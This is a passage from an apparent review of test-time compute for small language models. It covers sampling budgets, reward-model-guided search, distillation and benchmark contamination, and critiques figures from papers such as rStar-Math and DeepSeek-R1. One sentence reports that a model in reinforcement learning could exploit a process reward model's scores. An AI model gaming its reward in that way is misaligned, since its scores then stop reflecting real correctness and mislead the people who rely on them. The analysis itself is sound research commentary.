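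log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this equation, the best use of ten times the budget is a model about seven times as large that writes about 1.4 times as many tokens. So most of any increase should go into a larger model, even though the paper recommends small models for the budgets people usually have. The equation covers only Pythia on grade-school problems, and the numbers would differ for other models or problems.

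Their better-known result compares Llemma-7B with Llemma-34B, two open-weight mathematics models. Wu and colleagues trained both further on the same problems and then tested a search method of their own called REBASE. It starts by sampling a fixed number of opening steps. A reward model scores them, and steps with higher scores get more continuations. If B solutions are still unfinished, the number of continuations for step j is

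W_j = B · exp(R_j/T) / Σ exp(R_k/T)

rounded to a whole number. R_j is the step's score, the sum runs over all the current steps, and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. For example, suppose two steps score 0.9 and 0.7, T is 0.2, and ten solutions remain. The better step gets seven continuations and the other gets three. A step whose share rounds to zero gets no continuations, but the search still ends with the planned number of complete solutions, and all of them can vote. Monte Carlo tree search, an older method, uses many tokens on trial continuations that never become answers, and it did worse than plain sampling at every budget.

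The results on MATH-500 with weighted voting were:

| Model and method | Solutions per question | FLOPs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

With REBASE, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the 34-billion-parameter model's sampling result with about an eighth of the compute. When both models used the same method, Wu and colleagues reported a saving of about half. The large model with REBASE has the highest accuracy in their table, although they claim in the abstract that the small model with REBASE beats the large one under every method they tested. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that the small model with REBASE beats the large one with ordinary majority voting.

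The saving also depends on leaving out the reward model, which had 34 billion parameters in every run. For plain sampling, the FLOPs in the table work out to about 280 tokens per solution from the answering model alone, so they don't seem to include scoring. By the 2N rule, generating a token takes 14 billion FLOPs with Llemma-7B and 68 billion with Llemma-34B, and the reward model uses another 68 billion to process it in either case. With scoring included, a token from the large model takes only about 1.7 times as much compute as one from the small model, instead of almost five times. To match the large model at half the counted compute, the small one has to generate about 2.4 times as many tokens, so its total compute with scoring would be about 1.5 times the large model's. Majority voting needs no reward model, but it was consistently less accurate than weighted voting.

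Anyone who runs Llemma-7B with this reward model already has hardware that can hold a 34-billion-parameter model, so they could use Llemma-34B to answer the question instead.

Both 2024 experiments compare models from the same family, mostly on mathematics, and measure compute in FLOPs. Yang and colleagues list these limits as gaps in the evidence, and note that few studies count selecting an answer toward the same budget as generating the candidates. Their own experiment counts the dollar cost of every model call and includes programming and multi-step computer tasks. A later section covers its results.

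### Training a model for repeated sampling

Snell and Wu took trained models as given. A developer who expects to sample many answers might do better to train a different model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate which model that would be in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the actual text. With N parameters and D training tokens, the predicted loss is

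L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers estimate the other constants from a series of training runs. For a fixed amount of training compute, roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, and training on more than that is called overtraining.

Roberts and colleagues connect this law to pass@k in two ways. The simpler one adds a term, G/k^γ, that shrinks as the number of attempts k grows. They also set a limit on inference compute, C_inf, so that a model with N parameters gets k = C_inf/(2N) attempts. Doubling the model's size therefore halves its attempts, which favours smaller models more than the original law does. At a fixed training budget, a smaller model is trained on more text, so the best choice moves towards overtraining.

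The other way predicts coverage itself. Putting a model's average success rate into the formula for a single problem gives too high a figure, as the HumanEval example showed. Roberts and colleagues instead assume that success rates across problems follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They estimate both parameters from the predicted loss. Average coverage is then

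1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function. If a and b are both 1, success rates are spread evenly and the failure rate is 1/(k + 1), the same as in the earlier example.

In these experiments, every model has the same limit on training compute and the same limit on inference compute. FLOPs saved in training therefore can't be used for more attempts, as they can in Snell and colleagues' formula.

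The tests of these predictions used 85 existing models and 21 new ones trained on far more text than usual. All had between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The eight tasks were simple enough for models of this size, such as LAMBADA, which involves guessing the last word of a passage. On LAMBADA, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and reached 49.9% coverage, while the model that followed the Chinchilla law had 455 million and reached 27.3%. By the 6N rule, the smaller model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 20. Under the inference limit, the smaller model got about 27 attempts and the larger one about two.

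The overtrained models had higher coverage on all eight tasks, though some of the scores are too low to mean much. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they scored 0.14% against 0.07% for the others. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, but the best models were then somewhat less overtrained than before. That fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

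Roberts and colleagues fitted their laws to the 85 existing models and used them to predict the coverage of the new ones. The typical error was 2.8% for the simpler method and 8.4% for the other, and both slightly overestimated coverage. The researchers also extended the curves to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested, and nobody has checked the predictions near that scale.

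Developers already overtrain small models to make them cheap to run, and the new scaling laws give them another reason to do so. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly call this 290 times the recommended ratio, when it is about 14 times. Meta then trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

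These laws also describe only coverage and don't account for selecting an answer. An imperfect verifier caps final accuracy at a level that rises with the success rate of a single attempt. A law that included selection would therefore probably favour larger models than these laws do, except where a program can check the answer.

### When someone else has paid for the training

For someone who downloads open weights, both models are already trained, so the term with Dp drops out of Snell and colleagues' formula and the allowance falls to M. A model 14 times smaller can make 14 attempts with the compute the large model uses for one answer, or about seven if a verifier of the small model's size reads each attempt.

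The PaLM 2 results with 258 times the usual inference apply to a developer planning to train a model and use it lightly, not to a hobbyist or university group choosing between two models that are free to download. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for ordinary language tasks, these users would need 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer with the smaller model and would save nothing on training. The closest case to theirs in the experiment allowed 16 times the usual inference. It was the least favourable to the small model, which kept its advantage on easy questions but lost it on hard ones.

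Overtraining, however, helps this user. A small model trained on more text is more likely to be right on each attempt and takes no more compute to run, and the developer has already done the extra training.

Some tasks need fewer than M attempts. On the formal proofs that Brown and colleagues tested, choosing the smaller Llama 3 model over the larger one would have saved inference compute.

Otherwise, the main reason to replace a large model with many attempts from a small one is that the user can't use the large one. Its developer may not have released the weights, or the user may be unable to send private data to an outside provider. The large model may also need more memory than the user has, which FLOPs don't measure. Someone whose laptop can hold 7 billion parameters but not 70 billion can only choose between one answer from the small model and many. If the extra attempts make the final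 answer more accurate, they may be worth the wait even at more than M times the compute of a single attempt.

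## Tree search guided by models that score each step

Some of the boldest claims for small models come from searches guided by a process reward model. One claim is that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. But these systems run two models, and the reward model is often the larger one.

### How a model learns to score steps

A process reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score instead of the next token. It reads a question and a partial solution, and developers train it on labeled partial solutions.

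People can write the labels by marking each step of a solution as right or wrong, as they did for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) notes that this is often costly, and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2025) adds that even experts grade the quality of a step inconsistently.

Snell and colleagues used the cheaper method with PaLM 2, labelling each step by how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from that step. This needs an answer key but no human graders. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also lists methods that collect such labels during a tree search or train the scorer on final answers alone.

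Labels made this way are noisy. If the model finishes correctly 50% of the time from one step and 60% from another, sampling 16 endings from each will give the worse step the higher label almost a quarter of the time. The labels also depend on which model wrote the endings, and not only on whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from an earlier mistake while a weak one may fail after a correct step. This is a likely reason why scorers often do badly with other models.

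### A beam search that goes wrong

Suppose a beam search works on the soda problem with a budget of four solutions. In each round it keeps the two best steps and draws two continuations from each. These scores are invented:

| Round | Candidate step | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 3 × 12 = 36 cans | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1 | Three people drink 3 × 3 = 9 cans | 0.85 | Yes |
| 1 | There are 3 + 12 = 15 cans | 0.20 | No |
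| 1 | Six people drink 3 cans each, or 18 | 0.15 | No |
| 2, after "36 cans" | They drink 3 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 25 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2, after "36 cans" | Adding 3, 9, 8 and 5 gives 25 drunk | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2, after "9 cans" | The others drink 8 + 5 = 13, so 22 in all | 0.80 | No |
| 2, after "9 cans" | The others drink 4 + 5 = 9, so 18 in all | 0.35 | No |

In the third round, every continuation subtracts 25 from 36, and all four solutions end in 11. The correct step had a good score, but two versions of the same mistake scored slightly higher. Neither voting nor a better scorer at the end can select the correct answer, 14, because no solution ends in it.

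Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, saw this happen in late 2024 when it reproduced the search experiments of Snell and colleagues with Llama models. Its report, *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, found that all the remaining branches could come from one highly scored step. The company's remedy, diverse verifier tree search, divides the budget among separate trees and keeps the best step within each. In the example, one tree would start from "36 cans" and end in 11. The other would start from "9 cans" and keep the step that scored 0.80, which could lead to 14, but the search would return 14 only if the scorer preferred it to 11.

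Scorers do make such mistakes. Liu and colleagues show a geometry solution that uses the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle in place of another side and gives a length of 10 instead of √51, or about 7.1. The scorer gave the mistaken step 0.90 and the final answer 0.99.

Even so, beam search worked well overall for Hugging Face. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, beam search with 16 solutions was as accurate as best-of-N with 256. With 32 solutions, the model matched the accuracy of a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Beam search was worse than best-of-N on the easiest problems, especially with large budgets, and the separate trees helped in those same cases.

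Search is slower than one would expect from its token count, because the model has to stop for the scorer after every step. In Paniego's Hugging Face tutorial, *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Longer Thinking in LLMs*, best-of-N with eight solutions took 3.5 seconds on one question and beam search took 10.1. The reported token count is a third lower for beam search, but it covers only the completed solutions and omits the steps that the search discarded.

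### Monte Carlo tree search and rStar-Math

Beam search never goes back to a step it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the tree and passes through it many times. On each pass it follows a path, extends it to a final answer, and uses the result to update the credit of every step along the way. At each fork, rStar-Math takes the step s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = q(s)/N(s) + c · √(ln N_parent/N(s))

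Here N(s) is the number of visits to the step, q(s) is its total credit, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it. The constant c controls how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 2 and the search has gone through a fork ten times. It took step A eight times, with an average credit of 0.6, and step B twice, with an average of 0.2. The formula gives A a score of 1.67 and B a score of 2.35, so the search takes B next.

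Liu and colleagues left this method out of their tests because they considered it inefficient, and Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that it is. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), another survey, cites evidence that a simpler best-first search can compete with it given enough compute.

Guan and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search both to produce training data and to answer test questions. They collected 747,000 problems with known answers. Each step of a solution has a sentence and some Python code, and the search discards any step whose code doesn't run. Running the code prevents arithmetic errors such as 36 − 22 = 16, but code can run and still calculate the wrong thing. The search therefore also scores each step, adding 1 for every path through it that ends in the correct answer and subtracting 1 for every path that doesn't.

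Because the credit is noisy, Guan and colleagues didn't train their scorer to predict it exactly. From each point in a solution, they took the two next steps with the most credit and the two with the least, and trained the scorer to rank the good ones above the bad ones. For a pair with scores r₊ and r₋, the training minimises

−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This loss is 0.44 if the good step scores 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, and 1.04 if the scores are reversed. The scorer can be trained with labels that show only which step is better, without a measure of how much better.

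This ranking method helped only a little. With the same generator, a scorer trained directly on the credit reached 88.2% on MATH-500 and 46.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 89.4% and 50.0% for the ranking version, a difference of six problems on MATH-500 and one on AIME. Scoring individual steps made a larger difference, since best-of-N with a scorer for whole solutions reached only 82.6% and 26.7%. However, the comparison used equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens, which favours the search.

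The training had four rounds. In the first, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, wrote the solutions, and Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the best ones. In each later round, the newest 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions used to train the next one, and from the third round on, a scorer of the same size helped. The share of the 747,000 problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. Of 20 unsolved problems that the researchers checked by hand, 19 had a wrong answer in the key.

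In their abstract, Guan and colleagues report an improvement from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH-500. About 20 points of that gain came from training, since the trained model scored 78.4% when it answered once, and about 12 came from search with 64 solutions. On AIME 2024, training raised the score from 0% to 26.7%, and search raised it to 53.3%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 85.5% on MATH-500 and 44.6% on AIME 2024.

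They also claim to have done this without distillation from stronger models, which is only partly true. The first round used training data from a 236-billion-parameter model, more than 30 times larger than their own, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems and their answers. But the final 7-billion-parameter model does better on MATH-500 than the larger model, which scored 75.3%, so the later rounds improved it beyond what distillation from the larger model could have achieved.

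### One billion parameters against 405 billion

Liu and colleagues tested the idea most broadly. They took Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven scorers with 1.5 to 72 billion. For each generator they compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, mostly with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. Their main results set small models using the best of these methods against large ones answering once:

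| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Search, 512 solutions | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Search | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | One answer | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Search | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| o1 | One answer | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

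Several of these margins are tiny. The 1-billion-parameter model leads the 405-billion-parameter model by four problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and trails it by four out of 30 on AIME. Qwen2.5-32B had to extract the smaller model's final answers because some weren't in the required format. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, although the abstract says the distilled model beats both R1 and o1.

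Liu and colleagues also chose the best method for each model by its accuracy, and they don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose it. Seven scorers, three methods and four budgets make 84 combinations, and on a test of 30 problems, part of the best one's score will be due to luck. Hugging Face likewise used results on the test problems to choose the method for each level of difficulty.

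The 3-billion-parameter result is more reliable. Llama-3.2-3B leads the 405-billion-parameter model by 21 problems on MATH-500, and Hugging Face independently found that the same small model could outperform Llama-3.1-70B. So scorer-guided search can help a very small model outperform a much larger one on MATH-500, if compute is not limited and the large model answers only once.

### The scorer's share of the compute

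Liu and colleagues also claim that the small models use less inference compute, and that they reduce total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They give these FLOPs:

| Model | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B with search | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.65 × 10²⁵ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with search | 7.56 × 10²³ | 8.15 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 4.03 × 10¹⁸ |

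The totals differ by factors of about 225 and 79, and nearly all of the difference comes from training compute. By the 2N rule, the inference figures for the two Llama models correspond to about 51 million and 525,000 tokens. That is roughly one run through MATH-500, at 100,000 tokens per problem for the small model and 1,000 for the large one. Di in Snell and colleagues' formula is therefore almost zero, so whichever model took less compute to train appears to use less overall.

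The table also omits the scorer. Liu and colleagues don't specify which scorer they used with Llama-3.2-3B, but if it reads each generated token once, any scorer they tested would eliminate the claimed saving in inference compute. The small model would use about 1.1 times the inference compute of the 405-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, 2.4 times with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, and 18 times with a 72-billion-parameter scorer.

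The other systems also pair small generators with larger scorers. Paniego pairs the 1-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter scorer built on Llama-3.1-8B. Generating and scoring the 32 solutions needed to match Llama-3.1-8B takes about 36 times as much arithmetic as generating one answer of the same length with Llama-3.1-8B. rStar-Math uses a 7-billion-parameter scorer to guide generators with 1.5, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters. None of these systems would run as described on a computer that can hold only the smaller model.

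Training a scorer also takes a lot of compute. To produce the data for rStar-Math, Guan and colleagues ran 80 H100 chips for about two weeks in the first round (roughly 27,000 chip-hours) and 60 A100 chips for about 13 days over the other three (roughly 19,000). These figures don't include the training itself. People who download a finished scorer can skip this work, but anyone who wants one for a new subject might have to do it.

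### When the large model can search too

Liu and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5 models the same help as the small ones, and this is more informative than their comparison with the 405-billion-parameter model. The MATH-500 scores were:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Best method with a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
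| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

With a scorer, the models with 7 billion parameters or more reach accuracies within about a point of each other. This may be because the scorer, not the generator, now limits accuracy. Guan and colleagues concluded the same about their own system, in which the generators also differed much less after search than before it. The gap may also be small because MATH-500 leaves little room for improvement above 91%.

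Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with the 72-billion-parameter scorer and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The lower score still beats Qwen2.5-72B answering once and is slightly above that model's majority vote. The two small models together have only 14 billion parameters, so they would fit on hardware that couldn't hold the large model. On AIME 2024, however, the same pair scored only 33.3%.

Guan and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which generated as many solutions as rStar-Math while a 72-billion-parameter reward model selected among them. This setup scored 85.8% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 89.4% and 50.0% for rStar-Math, which used two 7-billion-parameter models.

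The two sides may have used similar amounts of compute. An rStar-Math solution takes an average of 5,453 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,693 on AIME, because the search generates many steps that go unused. By the 2N rule, the large pair uses about ten times as much arithmetic per token. The two sides would therefore use equal compute if the large pair's solutions averaged about 530 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,500 on AIME, which are both plausible lengths. This comparison is better evidence for step-by-step search than any comparison with a single answer, though the two sides also had different training data.

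### New models and harder problems

Scorers often work poorly with a model they weren't trained on. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama-3.1-8B with two families of scorers trained on solutions from other models, search did worse than a majority vote, which needs no scorer. Best-of-N usually suffered less from these scorers, because a bad score there affects only the final choice, while in a search it also affects which solutions get written.

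One of these scorers gave higher scores to short answers. Asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, Llama-3.1-8B guided by this scorer answered 660, which contains two sixes, and the scorer gave that step 0.87. With a different scorer, the same model found the correct answer, 2220, but wrote 2,419 tokens instead of 890. Liu and colleagues found that switching from the first scorer to the second nearly doubled the tokens at the same nominal budget, so searches that generate the same number of solutions can use quite different amounts of compute.

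Scorers built on Qwen2.5-Math transferred better. Their developers had used a language model as a judge to remove wrong steps that had been labeled as good. But no scorer helped as much on AIME as on MATH-500. Coverage rose a lot with larger budgets, while final accuracy improved only moderately, so the models were finding correct answers that the scorers failed to pick.

How much search helps also depends on the generator. Liu and colleagues found that small models did better with step-by-step search, while best-of-N worked best for the 72-billion-parameter model at every level of difficulty. A model that rarely makes a wrong step gains little from having a scorer check each one, and the scorer's errors still affect its results.

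### Test problems in the training data

Most of the striking results use Qwen2.5 models, and there is good evidence that these models were trained on some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested models on only the beginning of each problem. Averaged over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 when given the full text, 46% when given the first 60%, and 31% when given the first 40%.

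AIME answers are harder to guess from a problem's opening than the answers to some other problems, because they can be any whole number up to 999. Yet on AIME 2024, the model's accuracy fell just from 18% to 14% when it saw only the first 40% of each problem, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised some of them. The effect depends on how the model is prompted, though. In another set of runs, it solved three of the 30 AIME problems from the full text and none from the first 60%.

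*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that Qwen2.5 often reproduced the missing ends of older problems, while a Llama 3 model almost never did. The newer Qwen3 models did well on truncated problems from MATH-500 but far worse on those from AIME 2025, which is much more recent.

Memorised problems could make test-time compute look more effective than it is. If a solution was in a model's training data but the model doesn't reproduce it reliably, more attempts make it more likely to appear, and a scorer trained from the same model family may rate it highly. Comparisons between a small Qwen model and a large model from another developer are most affected. Comparisons within the Qwen family are safer, because both models were probably trained on the same problems. The Llama results are also safer, although a Qwen scorer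 may have helped there too. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, so their papers don't show how large the gains would be on new problems.

### Models already trained to reason

Reasoning models check and revise their own work, so an outside scorer has less to add. Liu and colleagues still found that search raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 92.4% to 95.2% on MATH-500 and from 63.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of six problems out of 30 on the latter. But they report no majority-vote result for this model, and voting without a scorer might have achieved much of the same gain.

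In late 2025, Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger comparison on AIME and GPQA Diamond with eight open-weight models, six of them reasoning models. Widening the beam never improved beam search much, and for R1 and QwQ-32B accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of two. On AIME 2024, a vote among eight answers beat beam search of width eight for all seven models tested with both. R1, for example, scored 83.3% with voting and 70.0% with beam search.

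This is weaker evidence against step scorers than it seems, because the beam search didn't use one. It kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, and these may not be correct. The smallest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results also may not hold for small models.

They recommend majority voting over many answers whenever there is enough compute. With less compute, the best choice depends on the model. R1 was right more often when its answers were short, even on hard problems, so they recommend starting several attempts and keeping the first to finish. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right on 45% of its long answers and only 22% of its short ones, so for that model they recommend a single attempt, run to completion.

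Step scorers may also work poorly with reasoning models. Two of the scorers that Liu and colleagues tested were trained on solutions averaging 237 and 333 tokens, split into steps of about 50 tokens. A reasoning model's answers are far longer and contain many false starts, so a search that drops every doubtful step may cut off attempts that the model would have corrected.

The distilled model answering once is a strong alternative to search. It scores 92.4% on MATH-500 and 63.3% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B guided by a scorer ten times its size scores 91.0% and 36.7%.

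## Small models trained to reason at length

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the last comparison checks and revises its own work in one long answer, so it needs no separate scorer or search program. Training a model to work this way has largely replaced external search as the usual way of using test-time compute. The published scores of such models combine the effects of better training, knowledge distilled from a stronger model, and the extra tokens. Someone with only a small model can generate more tokens, but may not have access to the better training or the stronger model's knowledge.

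### Rewards or a teacher

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used two training routes, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The first is reinforcement learning on questions with answers that a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r, mainly for being correct. Its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

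Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of the 16 answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the right one has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, all 16 answers are wrong 72% of the time.

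DeepSeek applied this to a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. During training on about 5.3 million sampled answers, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward didn't favour length. The finished model, R1, had further training on written examples.

The second route is distillation. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples from R1 and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them, without reinforcement learning.

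DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search in training, but abandoned both. The labels for the reward models were noisy, the model being trained could exploit their scores, and general reasoning didn't divide neatly into steps. Tree search also has far more possible moves in text than in chess. Guo and colleagues still consider process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but a reasoning model needs no second model in memory and adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

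DeepSeek's scores for the distilled models were:

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote among 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
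| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest model beats GPT-4o in mathematics but is well behind it on science questions and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model reaches 83.3% on AIME with a plain vote, the same score Liu and colleagues got from it with search. Their scorer may have been no more useful than voting.

Voting is an inefficient substitute for size here. Sixty-four answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model take about 14 times as much arithmetic as one answer of the same length from the 7-billion-parameter model, and the vote still scores slightly lower.

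### What the teacher contributes

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the teacher's. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. This result suggests that distillation from a strong reasoning model works much better than reinforcement learning alone, and it takes far less compute once the teacher exists.

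Practice alone is even less reliable for small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gains on AIME. Their answers got longer and more repetitive without getting better. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, did work. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, which took place after the starting model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So someone without a teacher can improve a small model this way if it already solves some of the problems, but 22.3% is still far below the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's 55.5%. (That model also had a newer starting point.)

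Extra tokens do little for a model that wasn't trained to reason at length. On 366 problems from 2024 contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though they use more tokens in total than one answer from R1.

### Forcing a model to think longer

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a little training can bring out long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is larger than the small models discussed here, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%.

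The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the chosen traces as ending in the right answer, so the model was probably learning a way of working rather than new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had already acquired the ability in its original training and the traces activated it.

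Budget forcing is a method of controlling how long a reasoning model thinks. The model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the thinking, a program inserts the marker early, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

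Forcing longer thinking raised AIME accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems, which is a small difference on such a short test. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared the models trained on 1,000 and 59,000 examples, their 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. On MATH-500, forcing raised the score only from 92.6% to 93.0%. The gains flattened after the marker was blocked six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into loops.

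So most of s1's improvement came from training on the teacher's traces, which also made its ordinary answers longer. Perhaps seven points came from tokens added afterwards. A hobbyist could do the training on rented chips, and the traces are public. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, describes a later version that used traces from R1 and several sizes of Qwen model. But someone working on a subject without published traces would still need a teacher model that is good at it.

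### The small reasoning models of 2026

The most striking result of 2026 comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*. Their 3-billion-parameter model, developed at the social media company Sina Weibo, has the highest AIME 2026 score among the small models they compare:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
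| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 77.5% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 85.0% | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

Xu and colleagues took the rival models' scores from reports, leaderboards and evaluation records, as Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, so these figures don't come from one common test.

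The same model's score can vary widely between testers. DeepSeek reported 28.9% on AIME 2024 for its distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, but *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on a rival family of models, lists 35.8%. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues reported a score about eight points higher than DeepSeek's. VibeThinker's nine-point lead over the next small model is not much larger than these differences, and its result doesn't seem to have been independently re-tested.

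The Loopie report also claims 80.4% on AIME 2024 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.6 billion of its 6 billion parameters per token. However, models may have memorised that test by 2026. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a Claude model that answered two AIME 2025 problems in about ten tokens each, too few to include any working. VibeThinker-3B may also have trained on problems from AIME 2026, because Weibo released it in June 2026, four months after the test, and relied on a filter for overlapping wording to keep test problems out of its training data.

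The best evidence that VibeThinker's skill extends to new problems is its record on programming contests from late April to the end of May 2026. Xu and colleagues had it attempt 32 problems four times each, and 123 of its 128 programs passed every hidden test. The comparison with larger models is harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.6 scores below GPT-5 mini in the same table. These scores may reflect how each model was set up more than its ability.

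VibeThinker-3B was trained on solutions from several strong teacher models, which Xu and colleagues don't name. The teacher models generated multiple solutions to each question, and all those that passed the quality checks were used for training. A second round used only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that Weibo's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model failed at least three-quarters of the time. The model then went through reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, and further training on its own best answers. The results tables cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much each stage contributed.

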